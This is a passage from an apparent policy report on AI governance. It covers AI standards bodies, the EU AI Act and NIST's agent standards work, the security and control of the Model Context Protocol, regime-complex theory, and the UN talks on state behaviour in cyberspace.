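Cihon recommended that AI researchers work mainly through SC 42, the AI committee that ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO had lost the contest over internet protocols, but he did not choose the IETF as his model because he needed enforced standards as well as network standards, and governments already wrote ISO standards into their regulations. He found no such mandates for the standards of the IEEE, the engineers' association behind Wi-Fi. He also thought experts had more influence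 in standards bodies than in the UN's Groups of Governmental Experts, which only give advice.

Cihon acknowledged several weaknesses in the plan. Countries had resolved few disputes under the trade rules on standards. Those rules cover products and the processes for making them, but not basic research, and governments can depart from international standards for reasons of safety or national security. Standards for safe conduct in fundamental AI research had no precedent. Among the leading AI organisations, only Google and Microsoft sat on the American committee that feeds into SC 42, and none sat on the British one.

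### AI standards in 2026

In 2019 SC 42 was drafting technical reports on the robustness of neural networks, on bias and on trustworthiness. In December 2023 it published ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard for AI that uses the same ISO template as the information security standard. Auditors can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that a particular model is safe. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) repeats Cihon's complaint that standards work concentrated on market efficiency and ethics, citing the 2019 report.

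The European Union has gone furthest in giving AI standards legal effect. Its AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, and leaves the technical detail to European standards organisations. If the European Commission accepts one of their standards as a harmonised standard, the law presumes that a company following it meets the corresponding requirements. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but these take extra work that few will want to do.

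This arrangement makes the law depend on the pace of standards committees. The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules largely because the standards were late. A 2026 regulation moved the main deadline by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and a second deadline to August 2028 (Mills, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendments mostly bought time. In October the Commission proposed a wider reform to cut the average time for writing a European standard from six years to four (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026). The reform would also let other standards organisations contribute, and would clarify when the Commission can use its own "common specifications" as a back-up.

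The United States relies on industry to lead on technical standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using other software. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, the initiative will support standards that industry writes, encourage open-source protocols, and fund research on the security and identity of agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes its planned guidelines as voluntary.

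The initiative is also meant to secure American dominance in the technology. Brookings (2024) had warned that such government strategies, which China and the European Union also have, can undermine the bottom-up research that makes international standards useful.

### The Model Context Protocol

The leading protocol for AI agents, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), came from a company, Anthropic. It released MCP in November 2024 to give AI applications one way to connect to outside tools, such as email accounts and databases. Without a shared protocol, developers may have to write 1,000 separate connections to link 20 applications to 50 tools. A shared protocol reduces this to 70 adapters, one for each application and each tool.

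MCP is therefore a network standard, and it spread the way network standards do. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, began supporting it in March 2025. By February 2026 there were about 70,000 potential MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers.

Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP will repeat the internet's experience with security. The internet's first users were a small community of researchers who trusted one another, and its designers gave security low priority. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that disabled more than 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online. Engineers went on to write more secure protocols, but network operators were slow to adopt them:

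| Protocol | Purpose | Standard published | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts traffic between a browser and a website | 2000 | Half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted HTTP by default in 2017 |
| IPv6 | Provides many more IP addresses | 1998 | About 50 per cent of users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Lets software check that an answer from the domain name system is genuine | 2005 | Below 10 per cent in 2026 |
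| RPKI | Helps networks check that routing information is genuine | 2012 | Only recently reached 50 per cent coverage |

IPv6 is mainly a response to the shortage of addresses, so it shows how hard the internet is to upgrade rather than how hard it is to secure.

The technology worked in all four cases, but operators had little reason to adopt it early. Suppose a security upgrade costs each network 20 units and earns it one unit for each per cent of other networks that have upgraded. When 5 per cent have upgraded, the next network would spend 20 to gain 5, so it waits. At 50 per cent it would gain 50, so it would upgrade. Adoption can stay low for decades even though every network would be better off if all of them upgraded.

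The IETF could write the HTTPS protocol but could not pressure websites to adopt it. HTTPS became widespread after outsiders changed the incentives. A project called Let's Encrypt made the necessary certificates cheaper and easier to get, browsers began to warn people about insecure websites, and the US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. In Cihon's terms, HTTPS needed the outside pressure of an enforced standard, even though the web itself had spread as a network standard.

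### A login flaw in MCP servers

MCP's first version had no compulsory login system. A March 2025 revision added one based on OAuth, a common method for letting an application into a user's account without giving it the password. It also recommended that servers let new applications register automatically.

Automatic registration is risky if the server accepts whatever details the application submits. These include a return address, where the server will send a short code that the application can exchange for access. An attacker can register their own address and send the victim a link. If the victim follows it and approves the request, the code goes to the attacker, who can then get into the victim's account.

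Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found flaws in automatic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested, or 96.6 per cent. Of the 7,973 live servers they started with, 2,428 used OAuth, and 1,118 of those advertised automatic registration. They then removed duplicates and servers they could not test from start to finish, which left 119. The 96.6 per cent figure therefore applies to a small group of servers that all used automatic registration, not to MCP servers in general.

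About 41 per cent of all 7,973 servers let anyone use their tools without logging in. Most of the open servers that the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 company records, including customers' names and addresses.

In November 2025, before this study appeared, MCP's maintainers responded to the problems with automatic registration by making a different method the preferred one. They kept automatic registration as a fallback so that older software would still work. A similar conflict arose in April 2026, when the company OX Security showed that attackers who could alter an application's settings might run any command on a user's computer. One proposed fix would have stopped every existing local MCP server from launching until its developer updated it. Anthropic replied that the protocol assumes trusted settings and that application developers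 are responsible for protecting them.

These cases show that compatibility already limits what MCP's maintainers are willing to change. They do not show that MCP is less secure than it should be at this stage. Bucknall and colleagues state that they have not established such a deficit and argue only that the conditions for one are present. Testing this would require data on how quickly server operators adopt fixes as MCP grows. The paper's four internet examples are all cases of slow uptake, so they cannot show how often security upgrades stall.

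AI agents also differ from the older internet in that some attacks on MCP work by tricking the AI model with misleading text. Developers replace their models every few months, and a new model could resist such an attack without any change to the protocol, or could introduce a new weakness.

### Who controls MCP

In December 2025 Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI, Google and other companies under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. The foundation sells membership in tiers. Its charter limits the top tier to eight members, and the same eight have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

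| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation and MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Who can contribute | Anyone | Anyone can contribute to MCP |
| Who chooses the leaders | A randomly drawn committee of participants | Each of the eight companies appoints one person to the foundation's board and one to its technical committee; the next tier shares one board seat |
| Length of service | Mostly two-year terms | MCP's two lead maintainers serve for life |
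| How the community can remove a leader | Petition and recall committee | No procedure |

Only the two lead maintainers can propose changes to MCP's own governance. During the foundation's first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI can each veto amendments to its charter.

Because the IETF, which began in 1986, may be an unfair comparison for a one-year-old foundation, Bucknall and colleagues also compare it with two other foundations under the Linux Foundation. One hosts the AI software PyTorch and the other hosts a set of cloud computing projects. Neither caps membership in its top tier, and both give board seats to lower-paying members. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer with final authority, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. The concentration of control over MCP was therefore its founders' choice, not a normal feature of such foundations.

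The paper warns that the lead maintainers could favour their employer's products or hold back a security measure their employer dislikes, and that nobody outside could replace them. It does not allege that anyone has abused this control. Unhappy developers are free to copy the code and start a rival protocol, but most of the companies that could support one already back MCP.

### Expertise, speed and the absent public

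Defenders of private standard-setting usually argue that companies know the technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* gives the example of the contest between two disc formats, Blu-ray and HD DVD, in which governments had little reason to intervene. Private bodies can also act faster. MCP's maintainers replaced their preferred registration method about eight months after introducing it, while a European standard takes six years on average. Concentrated control may even improve security, since a few people at the top can insist on it. For example, a handful of powerful software makers introduced the browser warnings that helped HTTPS.

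Critics reply that a company can dominate an open process by paying people to take part. IETF participants speak as individuals, but many do so as part of their jobs. Khare and colleagues used about 2.1 million messages from the IETF's public mailing lists to map who replied to whom, and ranked people's influence by how often they formed the link between others. From 2010 to 2019, the most influential tenth of mailing-list participants wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of all drafts. Of the 915 most influential authors in 2015–2019, 342 worked for ten organisations, led by Cisco and Huawei. Working groups were also more likely to adopt a draft if one of its authors came from Cisco or AT&T.

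These figures show that influence was concentrated, but not that the standards process was captured. The most influential participants had usually been active for longest, so their drafts may have succeeded because the drafts were better. The network also became less dependent on these participants. In 2000–2004, removing the top 5 per cent of participants would have broken up more than half of the network's largest connected group. By 2015–2019, the same effect would have required removing the top 15 per cent.

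Standards bodies that are formally open may still exclude people. Bucknall and colleagues cite research finding that the IETF's confrontational style discourages non-profit organisations. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that AI standards bodies should give more access to governments, companies and civil society, especially from poorer countries. Cameron Kerry had worked on ICANN's independence from the US government, first as an official and then as a lawyer, which is another documented link between internet and AI governance. In Europe, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request on 27 November for more openness in how harmonised standards are written.

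MCP's specification covers user consent, in which the public has a larger stake than in how an agent formats a request to a database. It makes users responsible for understanding and agreeing to every use of their data, although an agent may make many such requests during one task. Regulators and courts have argued for years about whether such consent is meaningful. Users have no representative on the foundation's board.

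## The regime complex: many overlapping institutions instead of one

Several bodies now set or discuss rules for AI, including ISO's AI committee, the European Union, the foundation behind MCP and the UN's Global Dialogue. None has authority over the others. The political scientist Joseph Nye described a similar arrangement in cyberspace as a regime complex in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014). Researchers have since applied the term to AI and argued over whether one strong institution would do better.

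### From regimes to regime complexes

Political scientists began studying regimes in the 1970s to explain how states cooperate without a world government. In Stephen Krasner's standard definition, a regime consists of the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which actors' expectations converge in one area of international relations. A regime is broader than an organisation. The trade regime, for example, includes both the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the expectation that each member will treat all the others equally.

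Most early studies examined one regime at a time. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that this approach missed how regimes affect one another. They studied the ownership of seeds and plant genes. For centuries, anyone could take a seed from another country and breed from it. By the 1990s, governments treated wild plants as national property, and companies could hold exclusive rights in the varieties they bred. The rules behind this change were spread across a 1961 convention on plant breeders' rights, agreements at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), an international network of seed banks, the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, and the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity.

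Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as an array of "partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". Nonhierarchical means no institution outranks the rest, so when two rules conflict, nobody can say for certain which one applies.

Overlapping institutions encourage forum shopping, in which a government or company takes an issue to the institution most likely to favour it. Developing countries dominated the FAO, and in 1983 they used it to declare plant resources the common heritage of mankind. The United States pursued stronger intellectual property rights in trade negotiations, where it could link them to market access. Developing countries used the biodiversity talks to demand a share of the profits from their plants. The WTO and the biodiversity convention had broadly the same members, but trade ministries dominated the WTO and environment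 ministries dominated the convention, and their rules partly contradicted each other. Some contradictions were deliberate. A government that cannot change a rule in one forum can promote a conflicting rule in another to force a new negotiation, a tactic that Raustiala and Victor call strategic inconsistency.

*The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2011) places regime complexes between a single comprehensive set of rules and complete fragmentation. Climate change is several problems, and governments differ widely in what they are willing and able to do about each. Some governments can therefore agree on one part, such as emissions trading, long before all of them agree on everything.

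Scholars still dispute the definition. Orsini, Morin and Young dropped the absence of hierarchy from theirs in 2013 and instead required three or more regimes that overlap and interact in potentially troublesome ways. Alter and Raustiala, in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (2018), want to make the absence of hierarchy central again. Inside a country, a court or legislature can usually settle a conflict between two rules. There is no agreed way to do so internationally, and in their view this drives the politics of a regime complex.

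### A map of cyber governance

Nye cites Keohane and Victor's climate article, and Keohane commented on Nye's draft. Nye wanted to correct the popular view of internet governance as a fight between the UN and ICANN. Western governments had lost a vote by 89 to 55 at a UN telecommunications conference in Dubai in 2012, and commentators were warning of a new Cold War.

Nye mapped 21 groups of institutions and activities, ranging from ICANN and the IETF to police cooperation, trade agreements, the World Bank and intelligence alliances. Many had other main tasks but still affected what happened online. Because the links between them were loose, a quarrel over one issue did not have to stop cooperation on another. For example, China and the United States could do business over the internet while disagreeing about censorship. Nye therefore thought a treaty for the whole of cyberspace might be counterproductive.

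He compared seven issues on four dimensions:

- **Depth** is how coherent the rules are, and whether general rules and specific ones support each other.
- **Breadth** is how many states and other actors have accepted the rules.
- **Fabric** is the mix of states and non-state actors. States control an issue with a tight fabric, and companies, engineers or other private groups lead on an issue with a loose one.
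- **Compliance** is how widely people follow the rules in practice.

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | High | High | Loose | High |
| Crime | High | Medium | Mixed | Mixed |
| Privacy | Medium | Low | Mixed | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Medium | Low | Tight | Low |
| Human rights | Medium | Medium | Loose | Low |
| Espionage | Low | Low | Mixed | Low |
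| Content control | Low | Low | Loose | Low |

Crime scores high on depth because the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime gives it a coherent legal framework, but only medium on breadth because just 42 states had ratified the convention by 2014. Russia and China saw its obligations as an intrusion on their sovereignty, and some developing countries expected enforcement to cost more than they would gain. Compliance was mixed, partly because many companies preferred to absorb their losses rather than report them.

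War has an older framework in the UN Charter and the laws of armed conflict. A GGE had agreed in 2013 that international law applied in cyberspace, but states did not know what this meant in practice, so depth was medium. Breadth was low because the most detailed interpretation, the Tallinn Manual, came from legal scholars associated with NATO, which limited its acceptance elsewhere. The fabric was tight because war is an activity of states. Nye's table lists compliance as "low", but his text calls it mixed and cites press reports that American officials had decided against cyberattacks in Iraq and Libya, partly for fear of harming civilians.

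The table's scores for human rights also don't match the text. The issue scores medium on depth and breadth, but Nye describes it as lacking both. He also sets no threshold between medium and high. The scores are best read as one well-informed person's impressions. They are useful for showing that issues differ, but less useful for ranking issues with similar scores.

Nye's forecasts have held up fairly well. He expected no single regime for cyberspace any time soon. He thought crime was ripe for an agreement between states, and the UN General Assembly adopted a convention against cybercrime in 2024. He doubted that states would accept formal arms control for cyberwar but thought rough rules of the road might develop, and in 2015 a UN Group of Governmental Experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms. The 2024 convention also complicated the regime complex, since there are now two global treaties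 on cybercrime instead of one.

### Should AI have one central institution?

Peter Cihon, who had written the 2019 report on AI standards, took up this question with two colleagues from Oxford and Cambridge in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020). The paper cites Nye's observation that internet governance is diffuse, with different venues for technical standards, crime, human rights and war. This borrowing from internet governance research is documented but small. The paper takes its definition of a regime complex from Orsini, Morin and Young, and most of its historical cases come from trade and the environment. It uses cyber governance mainly as an example of what happens when no institution is in charge.

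They weigh six considerations:

| Consideration | Favours | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One central body | The WTO carries so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties avoid trade measures that might conflict with its rules |
| Efficiency and participation | One central body | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own meetings and reports, strain countries with few diplomats |
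| Slowness and brittleness | Several bodies | In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in 8 months; the round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months |
| Breadth versus depth | Several bodies | Negotiators weakened the Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the case | Campaigners against landmines won a ban by moving to a new forum, but rich countries also moved intellectual property talks away from a UN body that favoured poorer ones |
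| Policy coordination | Depends on the case | Separate trade agreements eventually grew together into the WTO, but this took decades |

"Depth" here means how strict the rules are, whereas Nye used the word for their coherence. A central body will probably have to choose between strict rules and having every country as a member. Several smaller agreements can avoid this choice, because a major power can accept some rules without accepting all of them.

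Once established, a central body can be brittle. If companies capture it or it cannot adapt to new technology, there may be no other institution to take over, and its mere existence can block better proposals. Cihon and colleagues call this "a fate worse than fragmentation". But scattered institutions are also open to capture, because only rich governments and companies can afford to send people to every meeting.

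The same inequality affects forum shopping. The paper finds that the United States led most of the successful attempts to shift an issue from one forum to another. The US government signed the India summit's declaration while criticising the UN Dialogue. This looks like forum shopping, but it doesn't show that the government chose its forums to get weaker rules.

Some people object, as Mueller later did, that AI is too varied for any one institution to govern. Cihon and colleagues answer that energy and the environment are also hard to define, yet countries have ministries for both. A central body could also limit itself to a few high-risk uses, or to compute. This answers the problem of definition well, but the paper raises a harder one. The WTO had American support from the start, whereas the states with the most advanced technology have largely opposed a ban on autonomous weapons and a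 convention on cyberwar. If rivalry between powerful states is the main obstacle, they may just continue to disagree within a new organisation.

The paper therefore reaches no general verdict and recommends watching three things:

- **Conflict:** do the rules and principles of different institutions contradict one another?
- **Coordination:** do the institutions take steps to support each other's work?
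- **Catalyst:** does the complex organise itself to deal with problems that no institution covers?

Researchers could survey officials, map which institutions cite each other and use software to look for contradictions in their documents. The results could inform a decision on whether to centralise.

### A "weak" regime complex for AI

Interest in a central institution revived in 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence and the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that the search for a single institution had faded within a year. It predicts that several institutions will share four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, spreading AI's benefits and protecting collective security.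 A treaty that includes every country may be impossible for many of these tasks, but smaller groups could begin with voluntary agreements.

The Carnegie Endowment paper treats climate and global health as comparable cases but calls cyberspace a "cautionary tale", because discord among the major powers has produced extreme fragmentation there. This is much more pessimistic than Nye's view that loose links between institutions let rivals cooperate where they can. The two views are compatible if the major powers still have something to gain from cooperating on particular issues. They do on the domain name system, but Nye found that they have very little to gain from cooperating on espionage.

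*Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) describes the existing arrangement as a "weak" regime complex, in which institutions have some links but most work separately. The G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, for instance, drew on work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. But while all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency on its policy tools by 2023. Four standards organisations were active in AI at once, which let companies choose whichever suited them.

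Some gaps between institutions are harmless. Diplomats discussing autonomous weapons have little reason to coordinate with engineers who write risk management standards for businesses. The paper objects to fragmentation where a common position would help. For example, there are many competing sets of general principles for AI.

Roberts and colleagues want to strengthen this complex instead of building a central body. They propose that institutions align their goals, share information and agree on who does what, with an expert organisation supplying common evidence. They preferred a UN body for this role but doubted that states could create one, so they suggested the OECD as a stopgap. They also saw little chance of setting up several new institutions through a strongly democratic procedure. They were too pessimistic about this, since the UN set up its AI panel and Global Dialogue the following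 year. They were more accurate about rivalry between states, given the later American opposition.

Their main precedent is climate policy, and they cite Keohane and Victor and also Cihon and colleagues, but not Nye. The regime complex concept therefore reached AI governance largely through environmental politics. In *The AI governance regime complex*, Geith (2026) continues this line of work by mapping AI institutions along the dimensions scholars use for other regime complexes, and finds the institutions new and partly overlapping.

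### Frontier model safety and military AI in 2026

Nye's four dimensions can also show how two parts of AI governance differ. Frontier model safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from the most capable AI models. Military AI covers uses of AI by armed forces, including autonomous weapons. The scores below are rough judgements, like Nye's own:

| Issue | Depth | Breadth | Fabric | Compliance |
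|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model safety | Low | Low | Loose, becoming mixed | Hard to judge |
| Military AI | Medium | Low | Tight | Hard to judge |

Frontier model safety scores low on depth because no general agreement ties its main rules together. The G7 code is voluntary, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, and the American executive order of June 2026 only invites developers to give the government access before release. Breadth is also low. Twenty-eight countries agreed at a British summit in 2023 to commission a scientific report, but this did not commit them to any rules about the risks it would study. Four of the companies that build the models founded their own body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and the European and American measures are now bringing governments in. Compliance is hard to judge because a developer that declines a voluntary request has broken no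 rule.

Military AI has more depth because the laws of armed conflict apply to an attack whatever weapon carries it out. Its breadth depends on whether one counts the laws of war, which nearly every state accepts, or only the commitments specific to AI, which are mostly voluntary declarations from military AI summits. Nye faced the same choice with cyberwar and scored its breadth low, so the table scores military AI's breadth low too. The fabric is tight because armed forces decide how to use AI, although they increasingly depend on companies to supply it. Compliance is hard to observe because outsiders can rarely tell how much of an attack a machine controlled.

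Frontier models and military AI therefore need different work. States would have to agree on a common framework for frontier models, whereas they already have one for military AI but disagree about how to apply it. A single institution for all of AI would have to do both jobs, with different participants in each. The UN has so far avoided this problem by limiting its panel and Dialogue to non-military uses. In Cihon and colleagues' terms, the regime complex has been a catalyst for scientific assessment but has left a gap on military AI.

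### Explanation or description

Climate change, refugees, biodiversity, cyberspace and AI all have regime complexes, but the results differ greatly, so the label alone cannot explain them. Nye called his own paper a mapping exercise, and he used three older theories of regimes to explain why one issue had stronger rules than another.

Realists hold that the most powerful state creates and maintains a regime, so they would expect the internet to fragment as American influence declines. Liberal institutionalists hold that states build regimes when they gain from cooperating, because institutions make it easier to bargain and to detect cheating. Constructivists study how states come to understand their interests, which matters when a technology is new.

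Nye considered the realist account the weakest. Trade rules survived the relative decline of the United States, and nine countries have nuclear weapons instead of the 25 people expected in the 1960s. Liberal institutionalism better explains his highest and lowest scores. Almost every state benefits from a working domain name system, while states' interests in espionage diverge.

Defenders of the concept can reply that it explains what a study of one regime would miss. For example, the WTO agreement alone does not explain why many of the same governments signed conflicting rules on biodiversity. Later scholars have also tried to explain results by comparing how complexes are organised. Henning and Pratt (2021) argue that the relations between institutions determine whether states can exploit conflicting rules or swap one forum for another. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Westerwinter (2022) compare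 complexes by their hierarchy, their division of tasks and how actively someone manages them. The concept is therefore good at explaining how governments behave among many institutions. However, work on AI has mostly used it to map institutions, which cannot show whether they reduce any danger.

### Is a patchwork good enough?

The concept is also politically useful because it can make the lack of a strong institution sound deliberate. Busby (2011) defends "good enough" climate governance, adopting both that phrase and Stewart Patrick's advice to accept an ungainly patchwork of institutions and make the most of it. But he also asks whether these efforts add up to enough progress to prevent dangerous climate change.

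Keohane and Victor, who popularized the concept of a regime complex, judged that the one for climate change did badly on all six of their tests. The 2010 version of *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* lists these tests as coherence, accountability, effectiveness, determinacy (clear rules that people can plan around), sustainability and epistemic quality (rules that fit the science and can change with it). In 2011, Keohane and Victor still saw little reason to expect emissions to fall fast enough to limit warming to two degrees.

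They argued that a regime complex could do better than any comprehensive regime that governments would accept, and that spending years negotiating an unattainable treaty could divert effort from smaller agreements. This is a fair reply to someone who compares a real patchwork with an ideal institution. But it depends on a judgement about what governments will accept, which can change. The complex may itself make governments less willing to accept a stronger regime, since they can point to their many existing initiatives when someone proposes one.

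The climate comparison is also weaker for some dangers from AI. Partial agreements on emissions have partial benefits, because the planet warms more slowly if nine countries out of ten make cuts. But a single developer who mishandles a dangerous model can cause a catastrophe even if the other nine are careful. A patchwork of institutions therefore suits harms that build up gradually, such as bias in hiring software, better than harms that one careless developer could cause.

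A strong institution for such a danger could still exist inside a regime complex. The domain name system is at the center of the otherwise loose regime complex that Nye maps, and it has coherent rules and high compliance. Nye was willing to consider a treaty for that area alone. States could agree on strict rules for the most dangerous AI models and leave other uses to existing institutions, but they would need a shared interest as strong as the one that sustains the domain name system.

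## The United Nations talks on state behaviour in cyberspace

In Nye's comparison, domain names had coherent rules that nearly everyone followed, while the rules for war and espionage online were among the weakest. Since 2004, states have been trying at the United Nations to agree on rules for hostile cyber operations. The main result is a list of eleven voluntary norms, which a group of 20 states wrote in 2015 and every UN member has since endorsed.

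### How the talks work

The General Assembly starts a round of talks by passing a resolution that sets the mandate, which states the questions participants may discuss and the date by which they must report. The talks fall under the Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. UN documents call the subject "ICTs", short for information and communications technologies.

For each Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the Secretary-General chose 15 to 25 states from different regions, and each state sent one expert. The experts met in private and spoke for their governments. The group that wrote the eleven norms held four week-long sessions in 2014 and 2015, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). The group's members included the United States, Russia and China. Open-Ended Working Groups (OEWGs), which every UN member can join,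 hold their formal sessions in public.

Both kinds of group work by consensus, so a report passes only if no participating state objects. Drafters have to remove anything that even one government refuses to accept, or word it more vaguely. But no participant can easily disown the finished text.

The report then goes to the General Assembly. UNIDIR records that in December 2015 the Assembly unanimously called on all member states to be guided by that year's report. This gave the 20 experts' recommendations the political backing of the whole membership.

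| Forum | Years | States taking part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First GGE | 2004–2005 | 15 | No agreed report |
| Second GGE | 2009–2010 | 15 | Short report recommending further dialogue |
| Third GGE | 2012–2013 | 15 | Agreement that international law applies |
| Fourth GGE | 2014–2015 | 20 | Eleven norms |
| Fifth GGE | 2016–2017 | 25 | No agreed report |
| First OEWG | 2019–2021 | All members | Consensus report |
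| Sixth GGE | 2019–2021 | 25 | Consensus report explaining the norms |
| Second OEWG | 2021–2025 | All members | Three annual reports and a final report |
| Global Mechanism | Since 2026 | All members | Permanent; first plenary in July 2026 |

### From the first group to the norms of 2015

The first group failed partly because its members could not agree on what the talks should cover. Western governments wanted to discuss the security of networks. Russia and some others also wanted to discuss the information that travelled over them, which they saw as a possible threat in itself.

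The third group agreed in 2013 that international law, and in particular the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace. The Charter bans the use of force between states and allows self-defence against an armed attack. The agreement made it harder for governments to argue that cyberspace was beyond the law. The group did not decide when a computer operation counts as force, and states still disagree about this.

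The fourth group wrote the norms. China, Russia and four Central Asian states had proposed their own code of conduct, which the group noted but did not adopt. The eleven norms fall into four groups:

| Purpose | What states should do |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online |
| | Not damage or disable another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law |
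| | Not harm another country's emergency response teams (the specialists who deal with cyber incidents), or use their own teams for attacks |
| Cooperation | Work together to make ICTs more stable and prevent harmful practices |
| | Share information and help one another prosecute terrorists and criminals |
| | Answer requests for help from a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack |
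| Protection | Protect their own critical infrastructure |
| | Keep the supply chain for ICT products secure, and try to stop malicious tools and hidden functions from spreading |
| | Encourage people to report security flaws responsibly, and share the remedies |
| Fairness | Consider all the relevant information after an incident, including how hard it is to tell who was responsible |
| | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression |

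The wording of the norms leaves governments a lot of freedom. The infrastructure norm covers only activity that is "contrary to its obligations under international law", so it forbids little that the law did not already forbid. Each state also decides which of its infrastructure is critical. A government breaks the norm on misuse of its territory only if it knew about the misuse, which is hard for outsiders to prove. None of the norms mentions espionage.

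### Collapse in 2017 and two rival forums

The fifth group tried and failed to set out how international law applies. Its draft referred to self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that a state may take in response to another's unlawful act) and humanitarian law, which limits how armed forces may fight. Cuba objected publicly that such a text would legitimise military action in cyberspace. The American expert, Michele Markoff, replied that governments unwilling to affirm these rules seemed to think they could act there without limits.

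In 2018 Russia proposed an Open-Ended Working Group and the United States proposed another Group of Governmental Experts. The General Assembly approved both, so from 2019 two forums discussed almost the same questions. Scholars of regime complexes expect this kind of overlap when powerful states disagree.

Both forums reached consensus in 2021, although they could have produced contradictory rules. Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report* notes that the first OEWG reaffirmed the earlier GGE reports. States that had never had a seat in a GGE therefore took part in approving the GGEs' conclusions. The sixth GGE explained what states should do under each norm. It also resolved part of the dispute that had prevented its predecessor from reaching consensus. Its report noted that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and added that recalling the law's principles "by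 no means legitimizes or encourages conflict". This wording addressed Cuba's objection but did not settle how the principles apply to a particular cyber operation.

### The final report of July 2025

The second OEWG met during Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and still adopted all its reports by consensus. One result was a worldwide directory of diplomatic and technical contacts that governments can use to find the right person in another country during an incident. In March 2025 states practised using it in simulation exercises.

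States also expanded the list of threats they jointly recognised. In 2023 they added ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The year before, a ransomware attack on Costa Rica's ministries had led the country to declare a national emergency. In the United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), states noted that AI models had made malicious operations easier for people with fewer skills or resources.

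The talks made less progress on norms and law. Many states supported a checklist of practical steps for carrying out the eleven norms. Negotiators left it out as part of a compromise over new norms, according to Allison Pytlak, one of six experts who reviewed the talks in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Political tensions also defeated a proposal for a working group on international law.

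The report's main achievement was agreement on a permanent forum. France and the European Union had wanted one with specialised groups that would help states carry out existing commitments, while Russia had wanted a permanent OEWG. According to interface's *The new United Nations mechanism on cybersecurity*, many states rejected a forum with only plenary sessions because debates there tended to stay general. The Global Mechanism combines the two designs. It holds a yearly plenary on the OEWG's main themes and has two thematic groups, one for specific security problems and one for capacity building (helping countries acquire the skills and institutions they need). Every five years, a conference reviews how the forum works.

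### The Global Mechanism's first sessions

The Mechanism held its organisational session on 30 and 31 March 2026 under Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN. Russia opened by disputing how she had been nominated. Most speakers wanted López to choose the leaders of the thematic groups after consultation, but Russia, Iran, China and three other states wanted members to approve them by consensus. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* reports that the session closed without settling the appointment process or the agenda for July.

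By the July plenary, López had resolved enough of these disputes for work to begin. States adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027. Australia and Egypt now lead the group on security problems, and Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the group on capacity building. The security group will start with new threats to critical infrastructure. UNIDIR reports that Nicaragua and Venezuela still questioned the Chair's power to choose the groups' leaders.

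The plenary heard 324 statements in five days and made few decisions. On the last day Russia complained of "anti-Russian attacks" by Italy, and Ukraine replied that it was defending itself against aggression. López promised to preserve consensus but warned that it could not become "an endless negotiation over every word", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026). The thematic groups are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

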